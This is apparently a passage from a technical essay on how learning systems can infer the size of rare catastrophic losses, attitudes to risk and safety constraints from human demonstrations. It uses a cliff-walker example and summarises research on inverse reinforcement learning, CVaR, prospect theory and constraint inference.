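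When people act out of habit, their choices don't depend on the danger. A walker who puts on spikes every morning, ice or no ice, may never have thought about the risk, so wearing them on dry mornings doesn't show that L is at least 50,000, as it would if the choice were deliberate.

Mistaken beliefs are harder to deal with because they affect every choice. The demonstrator acts on the Δp they believe, while the observer divides by the true one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) models the *illusion of control*, the tendency to overestimate one's control over random events, by raising every probability to a power n and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With n = 2, a 1 in 100 chance of a fall becomes about 1 in 9,800. For someone with this illusion who won't spend a minute to remove the risk, L could be anything up to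 about 9,800 minutes. An observer who uses the true probability concludes that L is below 100 minutes. The learner would then take risks that the demonstrator would have refused had they known the true probability.

People also tend to give a small probability too much weight when they are told the number, and too little when they learn it from experience, because most of them have never seen the event happen. Skilled demonstrators have usually learned from experience, so they probably give rare events too little weight.

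Hong and colleagues asked how far such errors carry over into the inferred reward. They prove that in the worst case a tiny error in the model of the human can produce a very large error in the reward, though the example they construct is contrived. Under a smoothness condition called log-concavity, the expected error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the average mismatch between the model's behaviour and the person's. For false beliefs about the physics, they limit that mismatch to

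2·|A|·R_max/(1 − γ)² × (error in the believed probabilities),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the size of the largest possible reward or penalty. With four actions and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 800 if the worst penalty is 1. If the worst penalty is a million, the multiplier is 800 million, and the guarantee is useless.

The experiments were more encouraging. Inferred rewards improved steadily as the assumed model came closer to the demonstrator's actual behaviour, including in a moon-landing game with recordings of 10 people. However, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad in that game and the reward for reaching the goal in the grid tests, not the penalty for a disaster. The players often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and a learner that assumed they understood it could conclude that they didn't much mind crashing.

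A builder can catch some of these problems by comparing the limits that different choices place on L. If the walker spends 2 minutes to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk, L is at least 2,000. If the same walker won't spend 5 minutes to avoid a 1 in 100 risk, L is at most 500. No value of L fits both, so at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

### Changing the path

A natural response is to watch people in more than one situation. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why behaviour doesn't determine a reward function. Some of the ambiguity is only a matter of units, because adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, never changes what anyone does. The rest arises because one environment offers too few choices, and an experimenter can remove it by changing the environment.

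Their method first finds the best and worst states by having the demonstrator choose between pairs. For each remaining state, the demonstrator then chooses between getting that state for certain and a gamble that gives the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter raises α if the demonstrator accepts the gamble and lowers it otherwise, halving the remaining range each time. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the accuracy required.

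On the cliff path, the walker could be offered a choice between arriving a minute late for certain and a gamble that carries probability α of a fall and otherwise gets them there on time. The walker is indifferent when α = 1/L. Finding this α to within one millionth takes 20 rounds, rather than a wait for 485 million choices. But nobody could run the first round, which offers a coin toss between reaching the village and a fatal fall. Amin and Singh agree that it is unrealistic to let the experimenter change the environment at will.

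They also tested a limited version in which the experimenter could change a simulated 10 × 10 maze only by adding walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error in any square's reward was about 0.27. Choosing mazes at random left an error of about 0.97, and the smallest error from a single maze was above 5. Varied environments clearly help, and choosing them well helps further. But the simulated demonstrator never made mistakes and the maze contained nothing harmful, so the test gives little evidence about inferring L from real people.

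Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for noisy choosers. If we observe the same person in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, we can eliminate the free function v, leaving only one constant unknown. This still requires seeing every action in every state, including the fatal ones.

For a builder, the useful part of this is that situations often vary by themselves. Icy and dry mornings change Δp without anyone having to create a danger, and such variation can remove some of the confounds. Suppose a walker will spend up to 7 minutes to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk, and up to 3 minutes to avoid a 1 in 5,000 risk. Taken separately, these give L = 7,000 and L = 15,000. If the walker also gets some fixed side benefit from the precaution, such as avoiding a fine, it adds the same amount to both figures and drops out when we subtract:

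L = (7 − 3)/(0.001 − 0.0002) = 5,000.

The side benefit is worth 2 minutes. A precaution taken purely from habit would also be detectable, because the time spent on it wouldn't change with the risk.

The subtraction does not remove a consistent mistake about probability. If this walker believes every risk is a tenth of its real size, the true L is 50,000, but the subtraction still gives 5,000. Observing more paths on more mornings would give the same answer more precisely, and the learner would take the storm ledge.

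## Separating risk aversion from the size of the loss

The limit L ≥ c/Δp assumes that the walker weights a loss only by its probability, but many people don't. Someone who would rather lose 6 minutes for certain than toss a coin between losing nothing and losing 10 minutes shows *risk aversion*, because the toss loses only 5 minutes on average. Such a walker may give up more to avoid a fall than its size alone would justify, and an observer who ignores this will overestimate L.

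### One detour, two walkers

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is a standard way to describe such a person. It is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1, it is the ordinary average. At α = 0.1, the person judges a plan by its average loss over the worst tenth of outcomes.

Suppose a path carries a chance p of a fall that costs L, and otherwise costs nothing. With p = 1/1,000, one walk in 1,000 ends in a fall. A walker with α = 0.1 considers only the worst 100 of those walks, so the fall seems to cost L/100 per walk instead of L/1,000. In general,

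- if p is at most α, the perceived cost is pL/α
- if p is above α, the perceived cost is L, because every outcome in the worst fraction is a fall.

The formal definition gives the same answer. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) defines CVaR for an uncertain cost Z as the minimum over r of r + E[max(Z − r, 0)]/α. For the fall, with r between 0 and L, the expression being minimised is r + p(L − r)/α, a straight line in r. If p is below α, the line slopes upwards, so the minimum is pL/α, at r = 0. If p is above α, it slopes downwards, so the minimum is L, at r = L.

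A precaution that costs c and lowers a small p by Δp is therefore worth taking when c ≤ Δp × L/α. The previous section's method still works, but it bounds L/α instead of L. The range of 2,500 to 50,000 inferred from the walker's three habits therefore applies to L/α. If α is 0.1, L is between 250 and 5,000.

Ada and Ben are two hypothetical walkers. Ada has an ordinary attitude to risk (α = 1) and would suffer a huge loss from a fall (L = 10,000). Ben is strongly risk-averse (α = 0.1) and would suffer a moderate loss (L = 1,000). The table gives the most time, in minutes, that each would give up to remove a given chance of a fall.

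| Chance of a fall | Ada | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| certain | 10,000 | 1,000 |

When the chance of a fall is at most 1 in 10, they behave identically, so watching them for longer doesn't help tell them apart. The observer needs to see choices in which the chance of a fall is above Ben's α. Real data rarely contain such choices. Almost nobody would take a path with a 1 in 5 chance of a fatal fall to save a few minutes, so seeing someone refuse it reveals very little. People who do face such odds are usually already in an accident, with little time to react and few options.

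Ordinary data give a weak limit on α. If the amount a walker will pay keeps rising in proportion to the risk up to 1 in 500, α is at least 1/500. With L/α = 10,000, L could then be anywhere between 20 and 10,000.

A system that only has to reproduce Ada's and Ben's choices about small risks, one at a time, can ignore the difference between them, but that difference matters in an emergency. Suppose each of them is stuck on a crumbling ledge with a 1 in 2 chance of falling, and a rope would reduce that to 1 in 4. Ada would trade as many as 2,500 minutes for the rope. Ben would trade none, because the worst tenth of his outcomes are all falls with or without it.

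The distinction also matters when risks add up. Suppose Ada and Ben each run a delivery service that makes 10,000 trips a year, and each trip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fall. If they judge each trip separately, each counts the falls as a loss of 10,000 minutes a year. If they judge the year as a whole, Ada's figure stays the same, but Ben's drops to about 3,000, because the worst tenth of years contain about three falls on average.

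### The risk envelope

An observer may not want to assume that people use CVaR. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, assume only that the expert uses a *coherent risk measure*. This is any rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number and meets four conditions:

- If one plan costs no more than another in every outcome, its perceived cost is no higher.
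- Adding a certain cost to a plan raises its perceived cost by exactly that amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the perceived cost.
- The perceived cost of two risks together is at most the sum of their perceived costs taken separately.

CVaR meets all four, and so does the ordinary average. A theorem from mathematical finance shows that every coherent risk measure equals the largest average loss over some set of probability distributions, called the *risk envelope*. The envelope contains only the true distribution for a risk-neutral person, and every possible distribution for someone who always plans for the worst. For CVaR, it contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it truly is.

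So Ben behaves exactly like someone who has the same L of 1,000 and no risk aversion, but who believes that small risks of falling are ten times as large as they are. His cautious choice could therefore come from a large loss, strong risk aversion or an exaggerated belief about the risk. Singh and colleagues deliberately combine the last two so that one model covers both dislike of known risks and dislike of unknown probabilities. They assume that the expert knows the physics and which disturbances can happen, but not how likely each one is.

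When the observer knows the expert's costs, the method starts with every possible distribution and removes those that the expert's choices rule out. For each recorded choice, a linear program finds the highest average cost the choice could have under any distribution that would make it optimal. The expert's perceived cost can't exceed this maximum, so the method discards every distribution under which the choice would cost more. The remaining set always contains the true envelope, which means that errors can only make the inferred expert too cautious. In a simulation with three possible disturbances, about 20 choices were enough to come close to the true envelope.

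If the costs are unknown too, every equation contains products of a cost weight and a probability, and Singh and colleagues treat each product as one unknown. This is a more general form of the L/α problem, since the product for a fall is L times p/α. They then split the products approximately, using the fact that the probabilities add up to 1 and scaling the weights so that they do too. In a simulation with 200 choices, the recovered weights clustered near the true ones. But they can't guarantee this in general, and the simulation contained no rare disaster.

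### Ten drivers and an erratic leader

Singh and colleagues used a driving simulator to test the idea on people. Ten participants used a steering wheel and pedals to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, that car randomly carried on, sped up or braked (30% each), or changed lanes (10%). The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After about a minute of practice, each participant drove for one minute to provide training data and another minute for test data.

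Because drivers plan several moves ahead, the pruning method became too hard to compute. The researchers instead searched for the cost weights and the envelope that made the recorded driving most likely. They compared the result with a risk-neutral model, which also inferred cost weights but used the true percentages.

The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better than the risk-neutral model for all ten participants, with 2.6% to 22% less error (about 11% on average). The largest gain was for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back. That driver's inferred envelope put the probability that the leader would brake between 0.5 and 0.85, when the true figure was 0.3. For a driver who stayed about three car lengths back, the two models did about equally well, as expected for someone close to risk-neutral.

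The models differed most in dangerous situations. At one point, the cautious driver braked less than four car lengths behind the other car. The risk-sensitive model gave braking a probability of 0.89, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the driver would close the gap further. The risk-sensitive model made its worst errors when the cars were far apart.

The two models inferred similar cost weights for the same driver, but the one that included the driver's attitude to risk predicted much better. Changing the costs could not make up for leaving that attitude out. The leader braked 30% of the time, so the game had the frequent risks that real disaster data lack. This is why the result doesn't contradict the story of Ada and Ben, whom nobody can tell apart.

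The comparison doesn't isolate risk aversion, though. The risk-neutral model assumed percentages that nobody had told the participants, so part of the improvement may come from correcting beliefs. The game also didn't measure how bad a crash is. The closest thing to a crash penalty started at about collision distance and grew smoothly as the gap closed.

### Attitude as a curve

Economists more often describe attitudes to risk with a *utility function* U, which converts a total reward into how much the person values it. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) models a demonstrator who maximises the average of U(total reward). The demonstrator is risk-neutral if U is a straight line, risk-averse if U flattens as rewards rise, and risk-seeking if U steepens.

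Under this model, a person's choice can depend on what has happened so far. Suppose the options are a guaranteed €50 or a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. Many people would take the €50 if they had earned nothing yet, but gamble if they already had €1,000. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods can't represent this, because they assume the choice depends only on the current state.

Lazzati and Metelli take the reward function as given and infer only U. For the cliff path, that means someone has to supply the loss L first. Even then, the demonstrations may not reveal the walker's attitude to risk. In a world without chance, each policy leads to one total reward, and every increasing U ranks those totals in the same order. A walker who cannot slip would therefore choose the same path whatever their attitude to risk.

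Even when outcomes are random, many utility curves can fit the same behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli construct cases in which two such curves share no optimal policy once the environment's dynamics or rewards change. In another case, a policy that is nearly optimal under one curve is far from optimal under the other.

As with rewards, watching the same person in several environments helps. If the observer could see all the person's best policies for every possible combination of physics and rewards, only one curve would remain possible. No builder will ever have that much data, and the required environments include those with a large chance of disaster.

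Under expected utility, a fall raises a further difficulty that doesn't arise with CVaR. Scale U so that losing a minute lowers it by 1, at least for short delays, and let D be the drop in utility that a fall causes. A walker accepts a short delay c if c ≤ Δp × D, whether the chance of falling is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2. We can infer D from these choices, but not how much of it comes from L and how much from the shape of the utility curve. Larger probabilities don't help unless the walker also gives up something comparable in size to L. A strict believer in expected utility would reply that there is nothing to separate, because how bad an outcome is for someone simply means how much risk they would run to avoid it. That position is coherent, but it doesn't help a builder who wants the system to weigh harm without the person's risk aversion.

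Lazzati and Metelli also asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step game with four levels, where higher levels paid more. At each step they could collect a modest sum safely, give up the step's pay for a 1 in 3 chance of moving up a level, or collect double the modest sum, usually with a 1 in 5 chance of dropping a level. Ten of the 15 chose differently depending on how much they had already earned, which supports the model.

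The researchers then measured how far each participant's policy fell short of the best one under various curves. The average shortfall was 28% with a straight line, 13% with a risk-averse square-root curve, and 45% with a risk-seeking curve. Two participants fell short by about 1% or less under every curve, so we can infer almost nothing about their attitudes to risk from their answers.

Each participant had also answered eight questions about simple gambles, which the researchers used to draw a curve for that person. These personal curves gave an average shortfall of 22%, worse than using the same square root for everybody. Lazzati and Metelli think that people can't carry their attitude to a single gamble over to a five-step problem, and that the square root may happen to suit this particular game. Either way, an attitude measured in a questionnaire may not carry over to situations where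 a disaster is possible. The game itself didn't include a disaster, since the worst result was to win nothing.

### People who gamble to avoid a loss

If a person is risk-averse, L is smaller than c/Δp suggests, but some people seek risk, and for them L is larger. In *prospect theory*, a model from behavioural economics, people judge each outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, such as what they expected. Experiments with one-off decisions typically find that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose.

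In the usual formula, a loss of size x feels as bad as k·x^ζ, with ζ between 0 and 1, so each extra minute lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose ζ = 1/2 and a walker takes a 2-minute detour to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall. The detour is worthwhile only if √2 ≤ 0.001 × √L, which means that L is at least 2 million. The ordinary calculation gives 2,000. (People may also give the small probability too much weight, which would bring the figure down again.)

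Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, fit such a model to recorded choices. Their algorithm starts with estimates of the parameters, computes how the person would value each action, and converts the values into choice probabilities. It then adjusts the parameters to bring these probabilities closer to the data. This adjustment requires calculating how a small change in a parameter would alter the values, and their main theorem shows how to do so. The original formula is too steep near the reference point for a reliable calculation, so they use a slightly smoothed version. They demonstrate the method on a grid world and on a model of passengers reacting to ride-sharing prices.

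The parameters describe the person's attitude to risk, their patience and how noisy their choices are, but not the sizes of the outcomes, so this method too needs L from elsewhere. Ratliff and Mazumdar also show that the sampling error in each state shrinks with the square root of the number of choices seen there. If a walker enters a state beside the drop only once a year, the error for that state shrinks very slowly.

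### Choosing the question

A learner that can ask for particular choices doesn't have to wait for informative ones. In 2019, Chen and colleagues made an earlier version of the coherent-risk method more efficient by letting the learner request further demonstrations, according to Cheng and colleagues.

Cheng and colleagues go further and design the whole environment. They start with a finite list of candidates, each combining a cost function with a risk measure, and assume that the true combination is on the list. In each round, the learner sets the probabilities that follow from each action, sees which action the person chooses, and shifts weight towards the candidates that best explain the choice. Under technical conditions, any two candidates lead to different choices in some environment. The learner therefore eventually finds the true candidate if it picks environments at random, and in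 simulations it did so much faster when it chose them well.

This can separate Ada from Ben. If each must either lose 2,000 minutes for certain or accept an even chance of a fall, Ada takes the certain loss, because the gamble is as bad for her as losing 5,000 minutes. Ben takes the gamble, which is as bad for him as losing 1,000. Nobody should offer this choice on a real cliff, but a harmless choice also works. A coin toss between no delay and a 10-minute delay is equivalent to a certain delay of 5 minutes for Ada and 10 for Ben, so only Ben would accept a certain delay of 7 minutes to avoid the toss.

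A builder can use this method without the rest of the framework. Choices about known losses reveal α, and combining α with the L/α inferred from precautions gives L. Questions that use rare delays as well as coin tosses can also measure a very small α. One weakness is that the method assumes people have the same attitude to a late arrival as to a fatal fall. Another is the list of candidates, which Cheng and colleagues adopt mainly for simplicity. If every candidate puts the loss from a fall at 10,000 or less, no series of questions can lead to an estimate of a million.

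### From small stakes to disasters

According to Singh and colleagues, the economist Matthew Rabin's calibration theorem, published in 2000, shows that under expected utility even slight risk aversion over moderate costs implies unrealistically strong aversion over large ones. They give this as a reason to avoid the popular exponential utility function, under which a loss x counts as exp(λx).

Take the person who would just accept a certain loss of 6 minutes to avoid a coin toss between losing nothing and losing 10. Under exponential utility, this requires exp(6λ) = (1 + exp(10λ))/2, which gives λ ≈ 0.082. The perceived cost of a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000 minutes is then

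ln(0.9999 + 0.0001·exp(1,000λ))/λ ≈ 888 minutes.

According to this model, someone mildly wary of a coin toss would give up almost 15 hours to remove a tiny chance of losing 17. They would treat a tiny chance of a large loss L as a certain loss of about L − 112 hours. The low probability barely reduces the perceived loss, so a robot with this attitude would refuse to leave the hut.

CVaR fits the same coin toss with α = 5/6, since 5/α = 6. The perceived cost of the rare loss is then 0.1/α = 0.12 minutes, or about 7 seconds. The same observed choice is therefore consistent with both 15 hours and 7 seconds, depending on which formula the designer picked. Seven seconds is more believable, but the coin toss supports it no better. It relies on the assumption that doubling every cost doubles the perceived cost, which nobody has tested for this person at the scale of a fatal fall.

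Choices at intermediate stakes can rule out some formulas. For a coin toss between losing nothing and losing 100 minutes, the exponential model predicts that the person would accept a certain loss of up to 92 minutes to avoid the toss, while CVaR predicts up to 60. A builder with data on several sizes of delay should fit the formula on the smaller ones and test it on the larger ones. For losses larger than any in the data, the formula is still the builder's assumption.

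### Copying the attitude or allowing for it

Suppose the precautions imply that L/α is 40,000, and the builder believes that α is 0.1, which makes L 4,000. Two systems with the same data and the same estimate of L can then act differently at the storm ledge, where the chance of a fall is 1 in 10,000 and the ledge saves 2 minutes. A system that copies the walker's attitude to risk counts the risk of a fall as 4 minutes lost and stays off the ledge. A system that corrects for that attitude and is itself risk-neutral counts it as 0.4 minutes lost and takes the ledge.

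Lazzati and Metelli favour copying the person's attitude to risk. They count an imitation as good only if it scores well by the person's own utility function. That seems right when the person alone bears the risk, as with a wheelchair that steers for its user. As the driving game showed, a system that has to predict people must account for their attitudes to risk whether or not it copies them.

A system has good reasons not to copy every attitude to risk that people show. A driver who hurries because she is already late may be gambling to avoid a loss, as prospect theory predicts, and a pedestrian has no reason to share that gamble. Ben's risk aversion may suit someone who makes a single trip, but a service that makes 10,000 trips a year can predict its losses fairly well, so it may have less reason to be so cautious. And if Ben is cautious because he believes falls are ten times as common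 as they are, he might want the system to use the correct figure.

For rare disasters, though, I would not treat copying and correcting as equally safe defaults.

The system can estimate the ratio L/α from the precautions, but correcting for risk aversion requires a separate value of α, which data on rare falls can't supply. A builder who wants to make this correction should first measure aversion on known losses and check that it stays the same as the stakes rise. In the example, guessing that α was 0.1 sent the system onto a ledge that the walker would have avoided.

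## Inferring what is forbidden from safe behaviour

Some methods infer a *constraint*, a set of states or actions that are off limits, and then look for the best policy that respects it. They leave out the size of the loss, so they don't have to separate L from risk aversion. A planner that treats the storm ledge as forbidden stays off it whether crossing it would save two minutes or two hours. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that some requirements, such as a self-driving car not hitting pedestrians, are more natural as hard rules than as penalties.

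### The shortcut nobody takes

Suppose a meadow of fifteen squares lies between the hut and the village, and long grass hides an old mine shaft in one of them. The walker knows which square it is in, but the learner doesn't. Each step north, south, east or west takes a minute, and the walker wants only to avoid the shaft and arrive quickly.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
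| North (N) | walked | walked | walked | walked | walked |
| Middle (M) | hut | | | | village |
| South (S) | | | | | |

The direct route through M2, M3 and M4 takes four minutes, but the walker goes round by the north row, which takes six. If a competent demonstrator doesn't take a better-rewarded route, something on it is probably forbidden. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates this with an expert who takes the long way to a goal because the shorter bridge has a lion on it, which the reward function leaves out.

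One walk doesn't show which square is the problem, but other errands narrow it down.

| Errand | Squares between start and goal | What the walker does | Forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hut to village | M2, M3, M4 | goes round | at least one of M2, M3, M4 |
| N2 to S2 | M2 | goes straight across | at least one of M3, M4 |
| N4 to S4 | M4 | goes straight across | M3 |

Watching an errand from N3 to S3 would have located the shaft sooner. M3 is the only square between them, so a single walk that detoured around it would be enough to identify it as the shaft.

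The system infers the shaft's location from the walker's behaviour, but the designer makes avoiding it an absolute rule. The walker gave up two minutes to avoid M3, which shows only that crossing it is at least as bad as losing two minutes. The constraint forbids crossing M3 no matter how much is lost by avoiding it.

### Ranking the suspects

Chou and colleagues used this inference in 2018. According to Scobee and Sastry, Chou's team sampled routes that score better than the demonstrated ones and inferred that the forbidden region must include some part of those routes. Many regions usually fit, and the method doesn't identify the most plausible one. Scobee and Sastry proposed choosing the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely, and much of the later work builds on theirs.

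They assume that the probability of a route is

P(route) = exp(β × total reward)/Z,

where β describes how closely the person sticks to the best route, and Z is the sum of exp(β × total reward) over all permitted routes. Forbidding a square removes routes from Z, which makes the remaining ones more likely. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstrated route. The algorithm adds such constraints one at a time.

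The meadow shows how this can go wrong. If we count only routes of up to six minutes that never double back, there is one direct route and there are 20 detours. With β = 1, the walker's route has a probability of about 4%. Forbidding M3 would raise that to 1 in 8, because eight equally long detours avoid M3, but forbidding M2 raises it to 1 in 6, so the algorithm picks M2 (or M4, which does equally well). It then forbids the other of the two, which raises the probability to 1 in 2, and finally one square in the south row (any will do), which raises it to 1. The forbidden squares now explain the demonstration perfectly, but they don't include the square with the shaft.

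The two crossing errands correct this by ruling out M2 and M4, so M3 becomes the first choice. If the algorithm keeps going, it next forbids S3, which raises the probability of the first walk from 1 in 8 to 1 in 4. The only evidence against S3 is that the walker went north when the southern detour was just as short. The builder has to decide how large an increase in probability justifies another rule.

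A single bad demonstration can also hide a real danger. Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so if one demonstrator crossed M3 unharmed by luck, the method could never learn that the square is forbidden.

The method also can't distinguish what is dangerous from what is merely impossible. In one of the paper's examples, a driver never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because the engine can't. The method treats both limits as constraints. This makes no difference for an identical car, but a builder who applied the constraints to a more powerful car would keep an acceleration limit that has nothing to do with safety.

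### Finding a limit from the pressure against it

Inverse optimal control is another way to find the boundary. It uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which any best path under a limit must satisfy.

Suppose that keeping y metres from the cliff edge adds y² seconds to the walk, because the ground is rougher inland. With no limit, the walker would stay right at the edge, but in fact keeps 3 metres away. Moving closer from there would save time at a rate of 6 seconds per metre, so the choice makes sense only if there is a limit at 3 metres. The limit's *multiplier*, λ, is the penalty per metre that would exactly cancel this saving, which here is 6.

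In general, if x is the chosen path, r its reward and c(x) ≤ 0 the unknown limit, the conditions are

−∇r(x) + λ∇c(x) = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and λ·c(x) = 0.

The last condition makes λ zero unless the path touches the limit. A walker whose favourite route lies well inside the permitted area therefore reveals very little about where that area ends.

The multiplier λ gives only a lower limit on the penalty, not the size of the catastrophic loss. Any penalty that grows by at least 6 seconds for each metre closer than 3 metres would keep the walker in the same place.

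This approach needs very little data when the designer knows the form of the limit. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) used one expert recording for each of four simulated machines and learned the physics from the same recording. For a quadcopter flying round a spherical obstacle, the method recovered the squared radius of 64 exactly. For a four-legged robot that had to stay above a position of −3, it estimated the limit as −2.05. But the researchers had supplied the shape of each limit and the centre of the sphere, so the method had to infer only one number.

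A learner with less prior knowledge can ask for better demonstrations, as with the errand from N3 to S3. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the boundary and how uncertain that estimate is. The algorithm finds the most uncertain part of the boundary and picks a start and a goal for which the shortest safe path should touch that part. It then adds the new demonstration and repeats.

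In simulations of a wheeled robot with three different obstacle shapes, this method classified 99.56% to 100% of sampled points correctly as safe or unsafe. With randomly chosen starts and goals, accuracy was 94.92% to 99.12%. For a quadcopter, the method's accuracy was 99.19%, compared with 94.23% for random starts and goals. Most of the extra mistakes with random starts and goals were near the boundaries between safe and unsafe regions, where mistakes matter most.

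The demonstrators in those simulations were optimisation programs. Some settings allowed the algorithm to propose a starting point that it rated only 30% likely to be safe. That does no harm in a simulator, but near a real cliff someone would have to check each proposed starting point.

### Comparing people with an unconstrained learner

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the limit. It trains a learner to earn as much reward as possible and looks for places the learner goes but the demonstrator doesn't. It penalises those places, retrains the learner under the new constraint and repeats the process. In the meadow, the first learner would walk straight through M3.

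In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) describe this as a game between a policy that seeks reward and a constraint that penalises the policy as much as possible relative to the demonstrator. They prove that, with enough rounds, the procedure finds a constraint under which the learner earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and violates the true constraint only slightly more. The learned constraint may differ from the true one, but the guarantee covers only the demonstrated task and requires the true constraint to be among the candidates.

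The constraint may be useless for a different task. Many learners deliberately keep some randomness in their behaviour, so they occasionally visit every reachable state. This can lead the procedure to forbid every state the demonstrator didn't visit, as happened with S3.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues reduce this problem by combining several tasks that share the same safety rules. A kitchen robot should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Each task takes the demonstrator to new places, which the learner can then treat as safe. Their theorem for identifying the constraint exactly requires as many distinct optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, each going as far as the constraint allows. With 15 squares and 4 moves, that would be 60. They consider this too demanding and aim for safety on average across new tasks drawn from the same source as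 the old ones. That average can be good even if one unusual task leads straight to the shaft, so a builder concerned with disasters should be wary of it.

Training is also a problem, because a learner that doesn't yet know the limit will break it. This is harmless in a simulator, if the simulator is accurate enough. Some methods learn from a fixed dataset instead, but that dataset typically includes runs by policies that may have broken the limit while the data was being collected.

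### Better routes that nobody has to try

Zhang and colleagues combine the two approaches so that the constraint learner needs only safe demonstrations. Their method first learns a model of the physics from the demonstrations. It then takes 24-step stretches of expert behaviour, randomly alters the actions and uses the model to predict where each altered version would lead. These *counterfactual* trajectories exist only inside the model. If one earns more reward than the original, counting expected later reward, the method treats it as probably unsafe.

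The justification is again the shortcut argument. If the expert's path is the best permitted one and the predictions are exact, any path with a higher reward must break the limit somewhere. The predictions were approximate in the experiments, but on each of five simulated robot tasks, at least 92% of the selected trajectories contained a real violation. Sometimes the violation came late. On one task, none of the trajectories broke the limit at the first step, but 83% were breaking it at the last.

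Using counterfactuals alone, the learner inferred a constraint so strict that it rejected every step in the benchmark's mixed dataset, including the safe ones. Using only the optimality conditions made it too permissive on four of the five tasks. Combining the two came much closer to rejecting the right proportion of steps.

In four simulated mazes, the combined method's forbidden region had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true one, where 1 is perfect. ICSDICE, an earlier method for fixed datasets, scored 0.43 even though it also had data that could include violations. On the robot tasks, policies trained with the new constraints spent 35% to 97% less time breaking the limit than those trained with ICSDICE.

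These results are promising, but the remaining violations would be unacceptable if each one were a disaster. On the two worst tasks, the robot still broke the limit in 54 and 74 of every 1,000 steps. The researchers also used the mixed dataset to train the final policies, so only the constraint was learned without unsafe data. In two of the tasks, the limit was a maximum speed and the robot was rewarded for going faster, which makes violations unusually easy to find.

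### Preferences, habits and untempting places

A detour is evidence of a constraint only if the learner knows what the demonstrator wants. If the walker enjoys the view from the north row enough to spend two minutes on it, there may be no shaft in the meadow. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* includes this requirement in its problem definition by assuming that the reward function is available.

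Small errors in the reward can cause many more violations. Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to predict its values, and on one task violations rose from about 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps. Training the network to also match how the reward changes from place to place reduced this to 67. That extra training used the true reward, which won't be available to someone who needs a network to estimate it.

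The most practical solution is to record people where there is no danger. Scobee and Sastry learned a reward from people walking through an empty space, then used it to detect an obstacle that the walkers later had to avoid. Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DEMONSTRATE*, call estimating goals and constraints together "difficult and often ambiguous". For each robot task, they collect one set of demonstrations in which the unsafe region doesn't affect the best path and another in which it does. On the walker's hill, the first set could come from a similar path with no cliff. If the view there is equally good, a liking for it would show up as a preference.

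Even with the right reward, unfamiliar places can look forbidden. If the walker takes the northern detour ten times in a row, a method that assumes the walker chooses randomly between equally good routes will treat this as strong evidence that the south is forbidden, though the walker may only be following a habit.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents a method called SafeQIL. It estimates how likely each state is to belong to the demonstrations and penalises states that look different, rather than inferring a constraint. It also discourages the learner from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a similar demonstrated one.

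SafeQIL was tested on four simulated driving and navigation tasks, with 40 human demonstrations per task and three training runs. Its safety costs, a measure of how much it broke the hidden rules, were 30% to 92% lower than those of an unconstrained learner. The human demonstrators' costs were zero. A rival method had lower costs than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, but its reward collapsed on two of them. SafeQIL's reward was slightly negative on those two tasks, where the humans averaged about 14 and 7. Part of the improvement in safety may therefore come from failing to complete the tasks.

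The opposite error, missing a real danger, occurs where nobody has a reason to go. Stepping off the cliff doesn't shorten the walk, so under a strict version of the shortcut argument, the fact that nobody does it is not evidence of a constraint. The same is true of a second shaft at S3, so if someone later asks the robot to collect water from S3, the old walks give it no reason to refuse.

### When every option breaks a rule

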